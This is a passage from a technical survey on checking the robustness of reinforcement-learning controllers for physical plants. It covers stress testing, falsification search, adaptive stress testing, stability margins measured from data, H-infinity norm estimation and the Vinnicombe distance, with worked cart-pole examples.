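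The set also needs a size, whatever its type. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that worst-case designs often leave out some possible cases because the design problem would otherwise have no solution. The risk from the omitted cases can then exceed the risk that a probabilistic design openly accepts. For example, if the range from 0.05 to 0.20 kg contained only 97% of the poles in use, a worst-case proof over that range would still allow failure on the other 3%. A bound of 1% on the violation probability over all poles would then be the stronger guarantee. Unlike a worst-case proof, this comparison requires knowing how the poles vary.

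### Every environment, most environments or the average

Let p(m) be the violation probability with a pole of mass m, and suppose that the poles come from a factory, so that one can speak of a share of poles. Here are three claims about the policy that sound alike:

- No rollout fails with any pole in the range.
- For at least 95% of poles, p(m) is at most 1%.
- The average of p(m) over all poles is at most 1%.

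Four invented policies show how far these claims can come apart.

| Violation probability p(m) | No failure with any pole | At most 1% for 95% of poles | At most 1% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every pole | Holds | Holds | Holds (0%) |
| 100% for the heaviest 1% of poles, otherwise 0 | Fails | Holds (99% of poles) | Holds (1%) |
| 100% for the heaviest 4% of poles, otherwise 0 | Fails | Holds (96% of poles) | Fails (4%) |
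| 2% for half of the poles, otherwise 0 | Fails | Fails (50% of poles) | Holds (1%) |

The average claim can therefore hold even if the controller always fails in one environment in a hundred. Someone who owns a cart with one of the heaviest poles sees that failure in every episode. The claim about 95% of poles doesn't rule this out either, because it allows the controller to always fail for up to 5% of poles. It also allows an average violation probability of up to 5.95%.

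If a tester picks a new pole for every rollout, the policies in the second and fourth rows of the table both fail in 1% of rollouts, so the tester cannot tell them apart. Repeating the rollout several times with each pole would reveal the difference.

A strict enough bound on the average implies a claim about most environments. If the average of p(m) is at most 0.05%, then p(m) can exceed 1% for at most 5% of poles, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05%. A bound of 1% on the average implies only that p(m) exceeds 20% for at most 5% of poles. This argument is Markov's inequality, which *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses for starting states instead of environments.

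Zhang and colleagues use the strictest claim. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which no trajectory violates the requirement. Computing that set is intractable for a neural network in a random environment that the checker can only simulate, so they search for small deviations that cause a violation, a problem they call tolerance falsification.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) makes claims about most environments, by bounding the share in which the policy falls below a fixed level of performance. For a drone that flies in different winds, performance could be the probability of reaching the target without a collision. If each day has a new wind, that day's flights give only an estimate of the drone's performance in it, so the guarantee for unseen environments has to account for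 the limited number of both days and flights. The paper also notes that training for the average reward across environments often gives good average performance but poor performance in the worst environment.

### Where the confidence belongs

When the evidence is statistical, the claim also includes a confidence level. A complete claim for the cart-pole would be that, with 99% confidence over the draw of the test data, at least 95% of poles have a violation probability of at most 1%. Wu and colleagues write their guarantee for starting states in the same nested form, with the confidence level outermost.

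Having 95% confidence in the result for each condition is weaker than having 95% confidence in the results for all conditions at once. Suppose a tester tries 20 pole masses and computes a separate 95% bound for each. For any mass chosen in advance, the bound is correct with 95% confidence, but with independent data the probability that all 20 bounds are correct could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, the tester can compute each at 99.75%, which splits the permitted 5% error into 20 equal parts. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier guarantee for using the same confidence parameter at several stages without splitting it. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) makes the same distinction for starting states, with one theorem for any fixed state and another that covers the states together.

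Even the corrected bounds apply only to the 20 masses tested. Extending them to the masses in between requires either a limit on how quickly p(m) can change with m, or a random sample of masses, which would support a claim about most masses in the range.

The wording of a result can hide which claim it supports. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) calls a whole range of parameters "safe" with a probabilistic guarantee, though a small share of the values in that range may be unsafe. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a guarantee for most cases may be unacceptable in some safety-critical applications. Raising the confidence makes the guarantee for most cases more certain but does not extend it to all cases.

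### Which methods can support which claim

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, as the table sets out for the cart-pole.

| Claim | Methods that can support it | What the methods need |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails with some pole in the range | Stress tests and tolerance falsification | One failed rollout, on hardware or in a simulator that matches it |
| The loop stays stable near upright for gain, phase or delay changes up to a stated size | Stability margins, from data or from equations | A loop that is nearly linear for small movements |
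| No rollout fails with any pole in the range | Worst-case certificate | Equations for the plant, with bounds on their errors |
| The violation probability is at most 1% with one particular pole | Statistical bound from rollouts with that pole | Independent rollouts from the stated starting distribution |
| The violation probability is at most 1% for 95% of poles | Two-layer statistical bound | A random sample of poles, usually with several rollouts for each |
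| The violation probability is at most 1% on average over poles | Statistical bound from rollouts with a new pole each time | A random sample of poles, with one rollout for each |
| The violation probability stays below a stated level in an environment without test rollouts | Bound carried over from a tested environment | A limit on how much the environments differ, such as a measured sim-to-real gap |
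| A safety filter keeps the pole within its limit for every action the policy proposes | Certificate for the filter or its learned value function | Equations for the plant; rollouts alone support only a probabilistic version |

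## Stress tests and the search for the smallest failing change

In a stress test, the tester deliberately introduces a problem while the trained policy runs, then makes the problem worse until the policy fails. The tester needs no equations, only a simulator or a robot they are willing to risk.

### Injecting disturbances

A tester can interfere with the observations, the actions or the plant itself. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, did all three on a simulated cart-pole. They added errors to the four measured quantities (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), an extra force to the policy's push, or a tapping force to the top of the pole. They gave each disturbance one of five shapes over time:

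- White noise takes a new random value at every step.
- A step is a sudden offset that stays, like a miscalibrated sensor or a steady wind.
- An impulse is a short knock, here two time steps long.
- A sawtooth wave rises steadily, drops at once and repeats.
- A triangle wave rises and falls at the same rate.

The timing of a disturbance also matters. Glossop and colleagues started every step and impulse disturbance two time steps into the episode. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) tests a controller that plans ahead. Its tests apply one or two kicks per episode at random moments, so some can arrive when the robot is already in an awkward position.

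The disturbance levels should run from one that every policy survives to one that none does, as they did in the 2022 study. If the range ends earlier, the test never reaches the point of failure. The tester should also record the disturbance that reaches the plant. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise to the action and then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. If the policy is commanding 1, clipping removes every upward error, and the plant receives less disturbance than the level marked on the graph.

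A stress test usually produces a curve of average return against disturbance level. A gentle slope means that control gets less accurate, while a sudden drop usually means that the policy can no longer stabilise the plant. But the curve also depends on how the tester calculates the return. Glossop and colleagues score each time step between 0 and 1 and divide an episode's total by the number of steps it lasted, so a policy that balances the pole well for 40 steps and then drops it can outscore one that wobbles but keeps the pole up for all 250.

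Even a well-chosen return can fail to reveal constraint violations. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports returns and violations for several policies that fly a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, along a set path. With noisy observations, two of the policies had average returns of 151 and 152 but constraint violation rates of 4% and 77%.

Averaging over runs can also hide a rare failure. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) tests a policy in 100 simulations with random disturbances and presents the averaged response as evidence of robustness. If one run in 100 was off by 50 degrees, the average would move by only half a degree, and errors in opposite directions would cancel. The graph should therefore show the worst run as well as the average.

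### The 2022 cart-pole results

Glossop and colleagues compared four algorithms, with 25 test episodes at each level. PPO and SAC are ordinary algorithms, while RARL and RAP are designed for robustness. RARL trains the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to destabilise the plant. RAP uses a population of adversaries.

All four algorithms tolerated disturbances to the actions best. PPO kept an almost ideal score under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons. Sawtooth errors in the observations quickly brought every algorithm's score to zero, and triangle waves did so even earlier. A brief impulse in the observations had little effect even at very high levels, but a brief impulse of force could topple the pole. This is probably because a false reading disappears after two steps, while a push leaves the pole moving.

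The algorithms designed for robustness did no better overall than the ordinary ones. RAP scored highest with white noise on the actions, PPO with steps on the actions or observations, and RARL, by a small margin, with steps on the plant. In the sawtooth tests, RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC.

The finding that policies tolerate action disturbances best does not hold for every plant. Wan and colleagues tested a version of PPO that penalises violations. On the cart-pole, its violation rate was 40% with disturbed observations and 27% with disturbed actions. On a quadrotor that had to hold its position, the rates were 13% and 52%. The comparison also depends on the chosen disturbance levels, because an extra force of 5 newtons has no equivalent error in a measured angle. Each new policy therefore needs its own test at each place in the loop.

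Glossop and colleagues trained from random starting states but, for consistency, tested from only one. A single starting state is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it is a weak basis for a robustness claim because the tolerance can depend on the starting state, as it did for the one-dimensional cart. If the policy and simulator are also deterministic, 25 episodes with the same step disturbance will be identical, so repeating the test adds no information.

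### Training with noise and with varied plants

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with white noise at several levels, and the policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noisy observations reduced the score to nearly zero. When PPO trained with noise on the plant, doubling the training to two million steps didn't help.

Varying the plant during training worked much better. The table gives PPO's tracking error on the cart-pole (lower is better) after training on the nominal plant alone or on plants with random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses.

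| Test | Nominal plant only | Narrow range | Middle range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal plant | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Noisy observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A pole 1.5 times the nominal length lies outside the narrow range but inside the other two, which may explain the large improvement from the narrow range to the others. On a harder quadrotor task, the policy trained on varied plants no longer had a clear advantage.

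Testing only the extremes is also risky. In the first column, the policy trained on the nominal plant had a larger error when the plant's parameters were multiplied by 1.5 than when they were multiplied by 8. With noisy observations and actions, its average error was 2.5, with a spread of 6.0. If that spread is a standard deviation over runs, at least one run had an error well above 10.

Gu and colleagues found a different effect of noise in training when they added random noise to the observations or actions of PPO on a simulated running robot. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell further when the noise appeared only at test time. The two studies used different robots and noise levels, so neither result is a general rule.

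### Several disturbances at once

Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that need two changes. Suppose the one-dimensional cart starts at x = 1 and its position sensor multiplies every reading by s. Its first move takes it to 1 − b·s, and it stays safe as long as b·s is at most 1.5. The cart is safe with either a motor that is 30% too strong or a sensor that reads 30% too high, but with both, b·s = 1.69 and it enters the forbidden zone. One change can also offset another. A motor with b = 1.6 fails by itself, but the cart is safe if the sensor also reads 30% too low.

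*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) studies robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. It pairs each test under six simultaneous changes with tests under each change alone. Some trials pass every separate test but fail the combined one, and others fail a separate test but pass the combined one. The paper counts these two groups separately because they can offset each other in the overall success rate. Identifying which of the six changes caused a failure in the combined test would take further tests of smaller combinations.

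Glossop and colleagues found that most cart-pole policies had a lower error when the pole's length and mass changed together than when only one changed. Wan and colleagues argue that disturbances applied together often do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They apply disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics at once, but don't compare the combined harm with that sum.

A combined test can also be mild. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) applies measurement noise and external disturbances together to several learned controllers and to LQI, a classical controller that extends LQR to remove steady errors. The squared tracking error rose by only 7.6% to 10.5%. LQI still tracked best but used more control effort, while the learned controller TD3 used the least.

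Published tests still concentrate on single changes, partly because testing combinations requires many more runs. With six parameters at ten levels each, changing one at a time takes about 60 tests, while trying every combination takes a million. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing robust algorithms, evaluates 44 single perturbations and nine others, including combined ones.

### Tolerance falsification

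A tester can save effort by choosing each test based on earlier results. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a car. When one level passes and another fails, the method tests levels between them until it finds a pass and a fail at adjacent levels. The paper also reports results from the full grid of 1,152 trials as a reference. This kind of search finds a boundary between a pass and a fail, but it can miss a failure between two passes. Harm doesn't always grow with the size of the change, as shown by the PPO policy that did worse at 1.5 times the nominal parameters than at 8 times.

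Falsification searches more broadly, for any case that breaks a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual search, for a starting state and an input signal that make the robustness value ρ negative. The value of ρ guides the search towards near misses. To keep the search manageable, testers often restrict the signal, for example to straight lines between a few points. The search then can't find failures that need a signal that changes faster.

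Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change in the plant that makes the policy fail, since small changes are more likely in practice and a designer would want to fix those first. Their search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a change in the plant's parameters.
2. The lower layer keeps those parameters fixed and runs 100 simulations, looking for the rollout with the lowest ρ.
3. The upper layer scores the change by that ρ and by its distance from the nominal plant, then proposes another. It tries 100 changes in total.

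A simpler, one-layer search minimises the sum of ρ and the distance. This favours large failures over small changes. For example, a change of size 0.1 that gives ρ = −0.01 scores 0.09, while a change of size 0.3 that gives ρ = −0.5 scores −0.2, so the search selects the larger change. Keeping the layers separate avoids this problem.

Both layers use CMA-ES, an optimiser that tries a batch of candidates and draws the next batch near the best ones. Zhang and colleagues add a heuristic for cases where ρ gives little guidance. It compares the worst rollout on the changed plant with the worst on the nominal plant. If the two differ greatly, the policy has probably left the conditions it learned to handle, and the search continues in that direction.

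One example is a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Two multipliers determine how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. Zhang and colleagues compare two changes at nearly equal distances from the nominal plant (0.190 and 0.184) and with similar lowest ρ values (0.130 and 0.125). The first change's similarity to the nominal worst rollout is 0.900 and the second's is 0.995, so the heuristic favours the direction of the first.

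The tests covered six systems, with three runs of each search and 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the smallest failing change that each search found. Because the distances are normalised, readers can use them to compare searches on the same system, but not to compare physical tolerance between systems.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
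|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Each distance is a valid upper limit on how much change the simulated loop can tolerate. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a change of size 0.256 that makes the cart-pole policy fail, so the policy cannot tolerate every change up to that size. The limit applies to the real plant only if the simulator reproduces that failure correctly.

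A search that finds no violation does not set a lower limit on the size of the smallest failing change. On the lunar lander, the one-layer search used its full budget in all three runs without finding a violation, but the other search found one at a distance of 0.020. A tester with only the one-layer search might have concluded that the policy was robust. Even when a search finds a failure, a much smaller one may exist. For adaptive cruise control, the smallest failure found with the heuristic was at 0.138, but the search without it had found one at 0.110.

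The safe set can also have an irregular shape. For the car between boundaries, the search found no violation at one point 0.190 away from the nominal plant, but found a violation at a point only 0.156 away in another direction. A policy that shows no violation under a large change in one direction may therefore still violate the safety requirement under a smaller change in another.

Simulations take up most of the running time, so some newer methods try to predict which tests will fail. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model of the plant on the policy's training log and uses it to estimate whether a proposed test would end in failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines an easier-to-run stand-in for the real system with a few tests on the system itself. On tasks that included a four-legged robot, this method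 found up to twice as many failures as random sampling. A predicted failure limits the tolerance only once it occurs in an actual test, and a model trained on the policy's training data may be least accurate in environments that differ from the training environment.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, which is not always the smallest failing change. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it on ship systems.

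Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a cart-pole example in which a neural network balances the pole and the adversary chooses an extra force at every step. The adversary receives a penalty at each step, which is larger for less likely forces. If the episode ends without a failure, it receives a further penalty of at least 10,000, which increases with the cart-pole's distance from failure. The adversary therefore looks first for any failure and then for a more likely one.

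Suppose the natural force on the cart is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 newton. Apart from a constant, the penalty for a force of d newtons is d²/2. One push of 4 newtons has a penalty of 8, while four pushes of 1 newton have a total penalty of 2. If both sequences topple the pole, the adversary will select the four small pushes because they are about 400 times as likely.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure limits the probability of every other failure. But this limit applies to each sequence of disturbances separately. If the most likely failure sequence had a probability of one in a million, 10,000 equally likely ones would add up to 1%. Estimating the total probability of failure takes other methods. The limit also depends on an accurate model of how likely each disturbance is, and on the adversary finding the true maximum. Koren and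 colleagues warn that the adversary can settle on a local maximum instead.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the adversary tends to repeat one type of failure and to choose situations where failure is unavoidable. For the cart-pole, that could be a push that no controller could withstand. Such a failure correctly marks a limit of the policy's tolerance, but retraining can't raise that limit. Corso and colleagues found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of the driving task into the adversary's reward. Lee's article also includes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer can use it to check whether a retrained policy fails where the old one was safe.

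## Measuring stability margins from data

A stability margin covers only changes in gain, phase or delay, but these can have many physical causes, such as a worn motor, a low battery or a slow computer. An engineer can compute the margin from the plant's equations or, if they aren't known, measure it by changing the gain or delay until the loop fails, or by injecting a small signal and measuring how strongly the loop amplifies it.

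### Scaling and delaying the actions

In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) change the gain and delay directly. For the gain margin, they multiply every action by a factor κ and search for the values at which the loop becomes unstable. For the delay margin, they give the policy observations that are d seconds old and look for the largest d that keeps the loop stable.

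The delay margin is closely related to the phase margin, because a delay of d seconds shifts a sine wave of frequency ω by ω·d radians. Seiler and colleagues describe a loop with a phase margin of 29.1°, or 0.508 radians, at 1.78 radians per second. This loop therefore tolerates a delay of up to 0.508/1.78 = 0.285 seconds. A tester who didn't know its equations could find nearly the same answer as follows:

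1. Choose a list of delays, here from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds in steps of 0.05.
2. Start the plant close to its operating point and run the policy with a delay from the middle of the list, 0.20 seconds.
3. Let the initial motion die down, then check whether the state stays inside a small box around the operating point. Repeat the run a few times.
4. If every run passes, try a longer delay. If any run fails, try a shorter one.

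In this example, the controller passes with a delay of 0.20 seconds, fails at 0.30 and passes at 0.25, so the margin is between 0.25 and 0.30 seconds. Each test halves the list of remaining delays, so doubling the number of delays adds only one test.

Turchetta and colleagues give no formal guarantee that this procedure is accurate. One source of error is that a run can end before an unstable loop fails. For example, if the one-dimensional cart with policy uₖ = −xₖ has a κ of 2.01, just above the true margin of 2, each move multiplies its displacement from the target by −1.01. A cart that starts 1 cm away is 1.64 cm away after 50 steps, so it passes a 50-step test with a limit of 2 cm, but it would exceed that limit by step 70. Turchetta and colleagues repeated the test with longer runs for controllers with good margins, and found that some of them had only appeared to be stable.

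Chance can also hide a failure. A noisy loop that fails in 20% of runs still has a 33% chance of passing five in a row. A search of this kind can also miss a failure between two passing delays, because some loops regain stability at a longer delay. Testing every delay on the list avoids this but takes longer.

Like any stress test, the direct method has to make the loop fail, which can damage a robot.

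### Results on a Furuta pendulum

Turchetta and colleagues tried the method on a Furuta pendulum, which stands on the end of an arm that a motor turns horizontally. Their controller sets the motor voltage to a weighted sum of two angles and two speeds, so they only had to find four weights. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try.

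One version of the training maximised only the reward. Two others searched for good compromises between the reward and a measured margin, either the delay margin or the lower gain margin. Each version produced five controllers in simulation. A controller counted as stable at a given gain or delay if it kept the arm within 8° and the pendulum within 4° of their targets during the last second of each of five 5-second runs.

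Each controller then ran five times on the real pendulum under each of four conditions. The table shows how often the pendulum leaned more than 20°, which counted as a failure.

| Test on hardware | Trained on reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added change | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise on the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise on the angle sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
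| 2 g added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The margins came from a simulator, yet training with them greatly reduced failures on the hardware. Turchetta and colleagues think the gain margin may have worked better than the delay margin because its measurements were less noisy.

They also trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one on reward alone and one on reward and the lower gain margin. Neither failed with 5 g of extra mass. With 9 g, or with 10 g and a pendulum 8 cm longer, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs and the other failed in none. With 5 g and noise on the motor and sensors, neither failed, but the controller trained on the margin had the lower average return (−0.37 against −0.26). This is weaker evidence than the results from controllers trained in simulation, because they trained only one controller of each kind on the hardware and another training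 run could have produced a different one.

### The small-gain theorem

The other way to measure a margin keeps the loop stable throughout. It uses the uncertainty block Δ, which takes the policy's action v as input and adds an error w to it. The plant and policy together turn w back into v. Let γ be the H-infinity norm of this system from w to v, and let α be the gain of Δ.

According to the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable for every stable Δ with αγ < 1. The tolerated uncertainty is therefore any gain below 1/γ. To see why, let ‖v‖ be the square root of the signal's energy and let c be the part of ‖v‖ that comes from the starting state. The loop amplifies w by at most γ, and Δ amplifies v by at most α, so

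‖v‖ ≤ c + γ‖w‖ ≤ c + αγ‖v‖, which gives ‖v‖ ≤ c / (1 − αγ).

With γ = 4 and α = 0.2, the actions can be at most five times as large as they would be without the uncertainty. The bound grows without limit as α approaches 0.25.

For the cart with uₖ = −xₖ, an error w in one move puts the cart w metres from its target, and the policy's next action is −w. The loop only delays the error and reverses its sign, so γ = 1 and the cart tolerates any uncertainty below 100%. This agrees with its gain margin of [0, 2], but the small-gain result also covers errors that depend on past actions, such as those of a slow motor. A variation of the same theorem gives the disk margin.

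To measure γ, the tester adds a signal w to the policy's actions and records the actions v that the policy then chooses. The tester can do this in a simulator without access to its equations, and on hardware if w is small.

### Power iteration and time reversal

Injecting sine waves of different frequencies to find the largest amplification can miss a narrow peak between two of the frequencies. Power iteration instead constructs each input from the previous response, so the input gradually approaches the one that the loop amplifies most.

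Over N time steps, the input and the output are lists of N numbers, and a linear loop multiplies the input by a matrix G to produce the output. The largest amplification is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG, where Gᵀ is the transpose of G. Multiplying an input by GᵀG repeatedly strengthens the part with the largest gain relative to the rest. For example, each multiplication scales a part with gain 5 by 25 and a part with gain 4 by 16, so after ten multiplications the ratio of the first part to the second has grown by a factor of about 87.

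Running an experiment multiplies the input by G. Multiplying by Gᵀ, known as the adjoint system, seems to require the equations, because its output at each step depends on later inputs. The solution is to reverse the input in time, run an ordinary experiment, and reverse the output. This gives exactly the result of Gᵀ, because a linear loop that doesn't change over time responds in the same way to an input whenever it arrives. Tu, Boczar and Recht (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation*, set out the full procedure:

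1. Choose a random input u and scale it so that ‖u‖ = 1.
2. Inject u into the loop, starting from rest, and record the output y.
3. Reverse y in time, inject it from rest, and record the output z.
4. Reverse z in time. The result is GᵀGu.
5. Multiply this result by u step by step, add up the products, and take the square root of the sum. This is the estimate of the norm.
6. Scale the result of step 4 to size 1, use it as the new u, and repeat from step 2.

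Suppose a system's output is 2.5 times the sum of its current and previous inputs. A constant input of 1 gives an output of 5, which is also the system's norm. If each experiment lasts two steps and the first input is (1, 0), the output is (2.5, 2.5), which stays the same when reversed. Injecting this reversed output gives (6.25, 12.5), which becomes (12.5, 6.25) when reversed, and the estimate is √12.5, or about 3.54. The next round gives an estimate of 4.03, and later rounds settle at 4.05.

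For a system with several inputs and outputs, taking the transpose also swaps the inputs and outputs. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) handles this by exciting one input at a time. Each multiplication by the adjoint takes n² experiments for a system with n inputs and n outputs, or nine for a robot with three motors.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

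If the norm is estimated at 4, the loop appears to tolerate any uncertainty below 25%. But if the true norm is 5, only uncertainties below 20% are safe, and an uncertainty of 22% could make the loop unstable.

Power iteration usually underestimates the norm because no input can be amplified by more than the true norm, and the worst input may need more time than a finite experiment allows. In the example worked by hand, ten-step experiments raise the limit from 4.05 to 4.94, and 100-step experiments raise it to 4.9994. Tu, Boczar and Recht (2017) prove in *On the Approximation of Toeplitz Operators for Nonparametric H∞-norm Estimation* that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N² for N-step experiments, and that no faster rate holds in general.

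The required experiment length also depends on how quickly motions in the loop die out. If they shrink by a factor of ρ per step, the length in their result grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ)², so changing ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the experiments about 100 times as long. Loops close to instability need the longest experiments, and overestimating the tolerance is also most dangerous for these loops.

Suppose the cart's policy were uₖ = −1.9xₖ, which multiplies the distance from the target by −0.9 at each step. The true norm is 19, so the cart tolerates errors below 5.3%. With 11-step experiments, power iteration can't give more than 9.0, which suggests a tolerance of 11%, but a motor 11% too strong makes the loop unstable. Even with 100-step experiments, the estimate is only 18.3.

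Without noise, a norm estimate of 4 is a valid lower bound on the true norm, which proves that some uncertainty with a gain of 25% or less can destabilise the loop. Proving that the loop tolerates a given uncertainty requires an upper bound on the norm.

### Several uncertain components and model-free μ synthesis

If a robot has two motors, a single block Δ for both also allows one motor's command to cause an error in the other. Separate motors rarely do this, so the small-gain theorem can be too pessimistic. The structured singular value μ corrects for this by restricting the uncertainty to a given structure, such as a separate error for each motor. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest uncertainty with that structure that destabilises the system.

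Suppose an error at motor 2 changes the command to motor 1 by ten times as much, while an error at motor 1 changes the command to motor 2 by a tenth as much. The norm is 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees a tolerance of only 10%. But if the motors have separate errors of relative size δ₁ and δ₂, a signal that travels through both motors returns multiplied by 10·δ₂·0.1·δ₁ = δ₁δ₂. The loop is therefore stable as long as both errors are below 100%, and μ = 1. Testing one motor at a time would show no instability, however large the error, because the product is 0 when either error is 0. Seiler and colleagues warn that testing one channel at a time can make a system look more robust than it is.

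Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. The smallest norm that can be reached by changing the units of the signals is an upper bound on μ. In the two-motor example, measuring the signals at motor 1 in units ten times as large reduces the norm from 10 to 1 without affecting the uncertainty. Guerrero and colleagues instead adapt power iteration to find a lower bound from data. Their results were close to the lower bounds that MATLAB computes from the equations, but a lower bound on μ can't guarantee any tolerance.

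*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) uses norm estimates to train a controller meant to keep the loop stable under structured uncertainty and limit the effect of outside disturbances. The algorithm alternates between updating the controller and updating the scaling. With the scaling fixed, it trains the controller against an adversary to reduce the norm. With the controller fixed, it changes the scaling slightly in each direction to see which change reduces the norm.

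The algorithm was tested in simulation on two masses joined by a spring, with 25% uncertainty at each of two control inputs. After five rounds, the upper bound on μ was within 2% of the value from a standard method that uses the system's equations. Training took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, and the experiments used to estimate the norm were 100 steps long.

Keivan and colleagues knew that their norm estimates would usually be too low, so they added 0.1 to the first estimate and 0.005 to each later one. They chose these corrections for the example, and adding them doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the norm. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to converge, and its linear controller needs measurements of the whole state.

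### How much data a norm estimate needs

The norm is a single number, so estimating it might seem to need much less data than fitting a model of the whole loop. The 2018 paper by Tu and colleagues shows that, in the worst case, there is little or no saving. It considers a linear system whose response to a short pulse lasts r steps. The tester runs N experiments, and s is the ratio of the noise to the largest allowed input. If the tester chooses all the inputs in advance, the worst-case average error of any method is at least

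C·s·√(r·ln r / N)

where C is a constant. Fitting a model by least squares and computing its norm achieves the same rate. For methods that choose each input based on earlier results, as power iteration does, the lower bound is C·s·√(r/N). Up to constants, such methods can therefore reduce the number of experiments by at most a factor of ln r, which is 4.6 for r = 100. Tu and colleagues did not know of a method that provably achieves this saving. In both cases, halving the error takes about four times as many experiments.

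They also compared the methods on 100 random systems, with 200 noisy experiments on each. Fitting a model did about as well as the best adaptive methods. Power iteration stopped improving at a certain level of noise, even with more experiments.

Noise also affects training. Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, used power iteration to guide a controller search, which converged less well when each norm estimate used fewer samples. Their norm measures how strongly disturbances affect the control cost. It is useful for comparing controllers, but its reciprocal is not the tolerance to actuator errors, which depends on the norm from w to v.

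Fitting a model also makes it possible to put an upper bound on the true loop's H-infinity norm. If the model differs from the true loop by at most ε in this norm, the true norm is at most the model's norm plus ε. For example, if the model's norm is 4.2 and ε is 0.8, the true norm is at most 5, which supports a tolerance of 20% with the same confidence as ε. Calculating ε requires knowing how noisy the measurements are and how long the loop's response lasts.

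### The Vinnicombe distance between two plants

The Vinnicombe distance, or ν-gap, helps to check whether a controller that works on one robot will also stabilise another. It measures how different the two plants are for this purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the plants respond to a sine wave of frequency ω with the complex gains P₁(ω) and P₂(ω), the distance is the largest value over all frequencies of

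|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)).

Gains of 1 and 1.5 are 0.196 apart, while gains of 100 and 150 are only 0.003 apart. The formula applies only if certain curves of the frequency responses meet a condition on how often they circle the origin. Otherwise, the distance is 1.

The controller on the first plant has a margin b, also between 0 and 1. It equals 1 divided by the norm of the closed-loop map from disturbances on both sides of the controller to the plant's input and output. The controller is guaranteed to stabilise the second plant if b is larger than the distance between the plants, and may still do so if b is smaller.

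Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, estimate the distance without knowing the plants' equations. They apply the same input to both plants and compare the responses. The next input contains more of the frequencies at which the plants differ most, as measured by the formula above. They check the extra condition using data from the first ten experiments, because later inputs cover too few frequencies.

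They tested the method on simulated gas turbines with measurement noise. For a nominal turbine model and the turbine it was meant to represent, the average estimate approached the true distance of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. For two turbine types of very different power, it approached 0.3323 after about 100 rounds. They also compared a plant with a copy that had 1.8 times the gain and one extra step of delay. The formula alone gives 0.93, but the method detected that the extra condition failed and set the distance to 1.

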